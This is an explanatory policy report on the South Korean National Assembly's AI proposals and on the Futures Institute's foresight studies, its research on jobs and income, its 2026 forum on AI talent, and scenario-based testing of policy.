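The committee also proposed using AI to collect the opinions that citizens send to the Assembly and help answer them. It wanted to handle submissions faster and make sure none got lost. A summary of thousands of similar messages could still obscure an unusual objection, so legislators would need access to the originals. The committee also wanted to turn the system that the government and the Assembly use to exchange documents into an AI platform for managing that work.

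Lee had different priorities. The service asked for help developing AI tools for legislative support and a secure environment to run them in. Lee said access to national computing resources and outside data could improve the Assembly's support for lawmaking, as long as sensitive parliamentary material was strictly protected. He also hoped the Assembly's experience would become a model for other parliaments.

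The security condition matters because the computing resources would come through the executive branch, which parliament oversees. A member's question about a ministry can reveal what the member is investigating, even if the answer contains nothing secret. Bringing outside data into the Assembly's own network would be safer than sending members' questions to outside computers. In the account of the meeting, 김 does not say which approach Lee and Ha prefer.

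## The Futures Institute's scenarios, forecasts and expert forums on AI

The Futures Institute studies change over decades, and AI is one of its many subjects. Its work most relevant to AI includes a 2022 study of how digital technology could change jobs and incomes, and an April 2026 forum on training AI specialists. It is unconfirmed whether the institute has published scenarios for AI risks, for AI's effects on democracy, or for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people).

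### How the institute studies the future

The institute has three series of short reports. *Futures Brief* includes the institute's searches for emerging issues, *National Future Strategy Insight* covers long-term domestic policy, and *International Strategy Foresight* covers foreign affairs. The examples below come from *브리프형 심층분석 보고서* (2022), a collection of the institute's own summaries from January to early October 2022.

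The institute defines an emerging issue as one that will soon grow into a trend and strongly affect society. Its software scans a large body of documents and selects candidates by novelty, growth and likely impact. Experts then analyse the candidates. For one brief, researchers ran the software on 23,133 academic papers from the previous five years and identified ten issues related to conflict. For another, they collected 10,000 English-language documents containing the word "unprecedented" and found nine issues, including food shortages and marine heatwaves. Many of the nine involved several fields, so the researchers recommended that ministries discuss them jointly.

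Software lets researchers cover far more material than they could read, but it can only find what people have already written about. Academic papers often appear a year or more after the work they describe, a long delay in AI. The summary names four of the nine "unprecedented" issues, and none of the four is about AI, although ChatGPT came out that November. The other five may have included AI.

For long-term goals, the institute relies more on experts. About 60 of them, from the institute, state-funded research bodies and universities, spent a year on *Vision 2037* for a committee that advises the Speaker. They proposed 12 items for the next three governments to pursue. For each, they separated points of agreement from points of latent or already sharp conflict, which could help legislators see where compromise was possible.

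*Vision 2037* describes a future that its contributors wanted, which may differ from the one they expected. Heo, Lee and Min (2023) involved the National Assembly in a similar exercise for 2050, described in *Priority setting for 2050 future images and policy agendas*. They concluded that the preferred futures would require policies on sustainability, human rights and coexistence. Neither project was mainly about AI.

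The institute also surveys the public about happiness. The average score fell from 6.83 out of 10 in 2020 to 6.56 in 2021, and it fell more among groups that were already less happy. A similar repeated survey on AI could track changes in how many workers fear for their jobs, but it is unconfirmed whether the institute has run one.

Cha Jung-mi's team at the institute worked with scholars from 12 other countries to study the technological rivalry between the United States and China. They found that many governments expected a long rivalry and hoped to work with middle-sized countries whose technology they could trust. Cha's team wanted South Korea to become such a partner and the Assembly to support the effort through laws and budgets. The Research Service later made a similar proposal for AI partnerships with France, Central Asia and ASEAN.

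### Jobs and incomes

Yeo Yeong-jun, a researcher at the institute, wrote a 2022 study of how different paths of digital change would affect economic growth, jobs, industries and household incomes in South Korea. The study, number 42 in the *National Future Strategy Insight* series, covers digital technology in general, so AI is only part of it.

Yeo used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that represents a whole economy. Households work and buy goods, companies hire and produce, and prices and wages adjust until supply matches demand. A researcher changes one assumption, such as how easily workers can retrain, then solves the equations again and compares the results. The study therefore did not need a panel of participants. The institute's summary gives the direction of the main results, but the number of scenarios, the final year and the size of the estimated effects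 are unconfirmed.

Yeo projected that if laws and policies failed to keep pace with technology, the gains would go disproportionately to some companies and workers. Industries would become more concentrated, the labour market would split further between good and bad jobs, and income inequality would grow. If people instead had plenty of chances to study and change jobs, this split would narrow and household incomes would become somewhat less polarised.

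Yeo therefore advised updating the rules that affect how new technology spreads and expanding the platforms that spread its benefits. For workers, Yeo recommended a guaranteed right to learn, better support for lifelong learning and retraining, and new labour-market norms. The summary does not specify which statutes the Assembly should amend.

This advice depends on retrained workers finding jobs that technology cannot do as well or as cheaply. That assumption was reasonable in 2022 but is less safe now. By June 2026 AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a British government report. A worker might have retrained for either field in 2022. If AI learns new tasks faster than people do, training will do less to reduce inequality, and legislators may need to rely more on taxes and income support.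 Yeo's warning about inequality would still hold, and might be too mild.

In another of the institute's 2022 studies, Seong Mun-ju interviewed low-skilled workers early in their careers, workers who had returned to formal education, and people who had changed or interrupted their careers. Training was more likely to help them move up if they kept at it, built on what they had learned and gained results that employers recognised. The most effective type of training varied by occupation. A right to learn would therefore probably achieve little if it only paid for short courses that employers ignored.

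### Later work on AI

In June 2025 the institute published a report whose title translates as *Improving Virtual Convergence Industry Policy: Focusing on the AI Transition and Value Shift*. It is listed in *정책지식생태계 보고서 클리핑 007* (2025), a list of new policy reports. "Virtual convergence" is the South Korean term for virtual worlds and related technologies. The title suggests that the report is about how support for that industry should change as value moves towards AI, but its findings are unconfirmed.

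The institute apparently missed a good opportunity to compare South Korea with other countries. In 2024 EPTA, the technology-assessment network to which it belongs, published *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report in which each contributor wrote about AI in its own country or region. The chapters cover AI in political campaigning, the use of AI in parliaments and the public sector, and democratic control of AI. Nineteen of the network's 25 members contributed, including Japan's, but the report has no chapter on South Korea.

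Such comparisons can be practical. In France, for example, a language model summarises amendments and assigns them to the right committee and ministry. EPTA reports that this takes 15 minutes, down from six to ten hours.

### The April 2026 forum on AI talent

On 22 April 2026 the institute held a forum on AI talent at the National Assembly with the National AI Strategy Committee and the National Academy of Engineering of Korea. The main speaker, Ye Young-jun of Gachon University, argued that South Korea loses potential specialists at every stage of their education and careers.

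According to Ye, the problem starts in high school, where students avoid mathematics and science and the strongest go on to study medicine or law. Programmes for gifted students do not connect well with later stages. Universities are too rigid to combine AI with other subjects, and regulations make it hard for them to offer joint degrees or recognise each other's credits. Research funding favours short, competitive projects by individuals, so teams struggle to build expertise over many years.

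Ye wanted policymakers to stop treating AI talent as a single category and to distinguish people by field, level, function and role instead. He also wanted them to make it easier for people to move between these categories. He proposed a presidential committee on AI talent to set priorities and coordinate the ministries, so that policies on talent, industry, science and employment fit together.

South Korea already has a presidential committee for AI, which co-hosted the forum. Two months earlier, its AI action plan for 2026–2028 had listed securing core AI talent as one of 12 strategic areas. A separate committee could pay more attention to schools and employment, but the two would need to settle who decides what. The new committee might also have no say over ministries' budgets, the weakness the Research Service had identified in the existing one. Giving the existing committee a stronger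 role in talent policy would probably be simpler.

Kim Ki-sik, the institute's president, said separately that South Korea produces far too few highly skilled AI specialists compared with its competitors and is losing core talent abroad at a serious rate. He called for a fundamental redesign of national strategy. The Asia Business Daily does not report that he endorsed Ye's committee, and it gives no figures for the shortage or the emigration.

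Those figures matter because training too few specialists and losing them abroad are problems that need different solutions. More university places would help with the first. But if graduates leave for better pay or research conditions, many of the additional graduates may leave too, and the money might be better spent on keeping them. Legislators would need to know how many specialists go abroad, why they go and how many return.

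Speaker Woo Won-shik told the forum that diagnosis, policy design and implementation had to be connected, and promised the Assembly would keep working on AI talent. None of the eight bills to amend the AI Basic Act that 안 described that August deals with talent, but the bills are a poor test of the forum's influence because a change to education law or the budget would be a more natural way to act on Ye's advice.

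A forum can quickly bring a problem to legislators' attention and put them in touch with people who understand it. It is much weaker as evidence that a diagnosis is right, because the organisers choose the speakers. Here, a professor described a shortage of scientists and engineers at an event that an engineering academy had helped organise. The diagnosis may well be correct, but university teachers and engineers also stand to gain from more spending on training. A medical school dean or an economist who studies wages might have explained the students' choices differently.

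### Kim Hyeongon's columns

Kim Hyeongon (also written Kim Hyungon), one of Kim Ki-sik's predecessors, has been much more optimistic about AI. As the institute's president in 2022, he recommended using AI to give everyone a personalised education. He returned to the subject in two columns for Asia Business Daily, *The Future of the AI Era... Shaped by Humanity* in July 2023, when he still led the institute, and *AI Megatrends and Future Strategies* in July 2025, after he had left. Both columns give his personal views, not the institute's research.

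In the 2023 column he discussed *AI 2041*, a book of ten stories about life with AI. In one, every child has an AI partner by the age of four. He wrote that the book's scenarios were at least 80% technically achievable by around 2041. That estimate covers only technical feasibility, not how likely parents are to want such a partner for their children or governments are to allow it.

Kim Hyeongon also predicted that everyone would soon be able to use powerful general-purpose AI anywhere. That has largely come true for people with internet access, and about half of South Korean workers use generative AI in their jobs. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence soon, and two years later wrote that it had "already far surpassed it". That claim is closer to the truth at the end of 2026 than it was in July 2025, but he named no tasks or measures to check it properly against.

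The 2025 column describes three "unstoppable" trends: AI keeps getting more intelligent; it becomes more like a person, partly through humanoid robots; and human qualities such as empathy and critical thinking become more valuable. Kim Hyeongon thought AI would become so easy to use that differences in people's ability to use it would shrink. But equal skill would not prevent the danger described in Yeo's study, that technology can increase inequality if its profits go to a few companies.

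His view also conflicts with the forum's case for training more specialists, because he and the forum's speakers assumed different things about how much expert work AI will take over. If intellectual ability stops being scarce, as he expects, a large programme to train more AI engineers could be a poor investment.

### Testing a policy against several futures

Scenarios are useful for disagreements like this because legislators do not have to decide in advance who is right. A scenario describes what would follow from a set of assumptions. Scenarios in the same study may contradict each other, and none needs to be the most likely outcome. The Government Office for Science uses five scenarios for AI in 2030 to test policymakers' assumptions and look for policies that would work in different futures.

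Legislators could test Ye's ideas in the same way. A student who entered high school in 2026 and went on to a doctorate would probably finish in the late 2030s. If AI progress slows, South Korea may badly need that person. If AI systems do most AI research by then, it may need far fewer engineers and more people who can supervise AI in hospitals, courts or factories. Removing the rules that obstruct joint degrees would cost little and be useful in either case, while a large, permanent expansion of AI departments would be riskier.

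The scenarios also go out of date. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. The Futures Institute often works with much longer horizons, such as 2037 and 2050, so any AI scenarios it produces would need regular revision. A good start could be to run Yeo's model again, this time assuming that AI takes over many of the jobs that workers retrain for.
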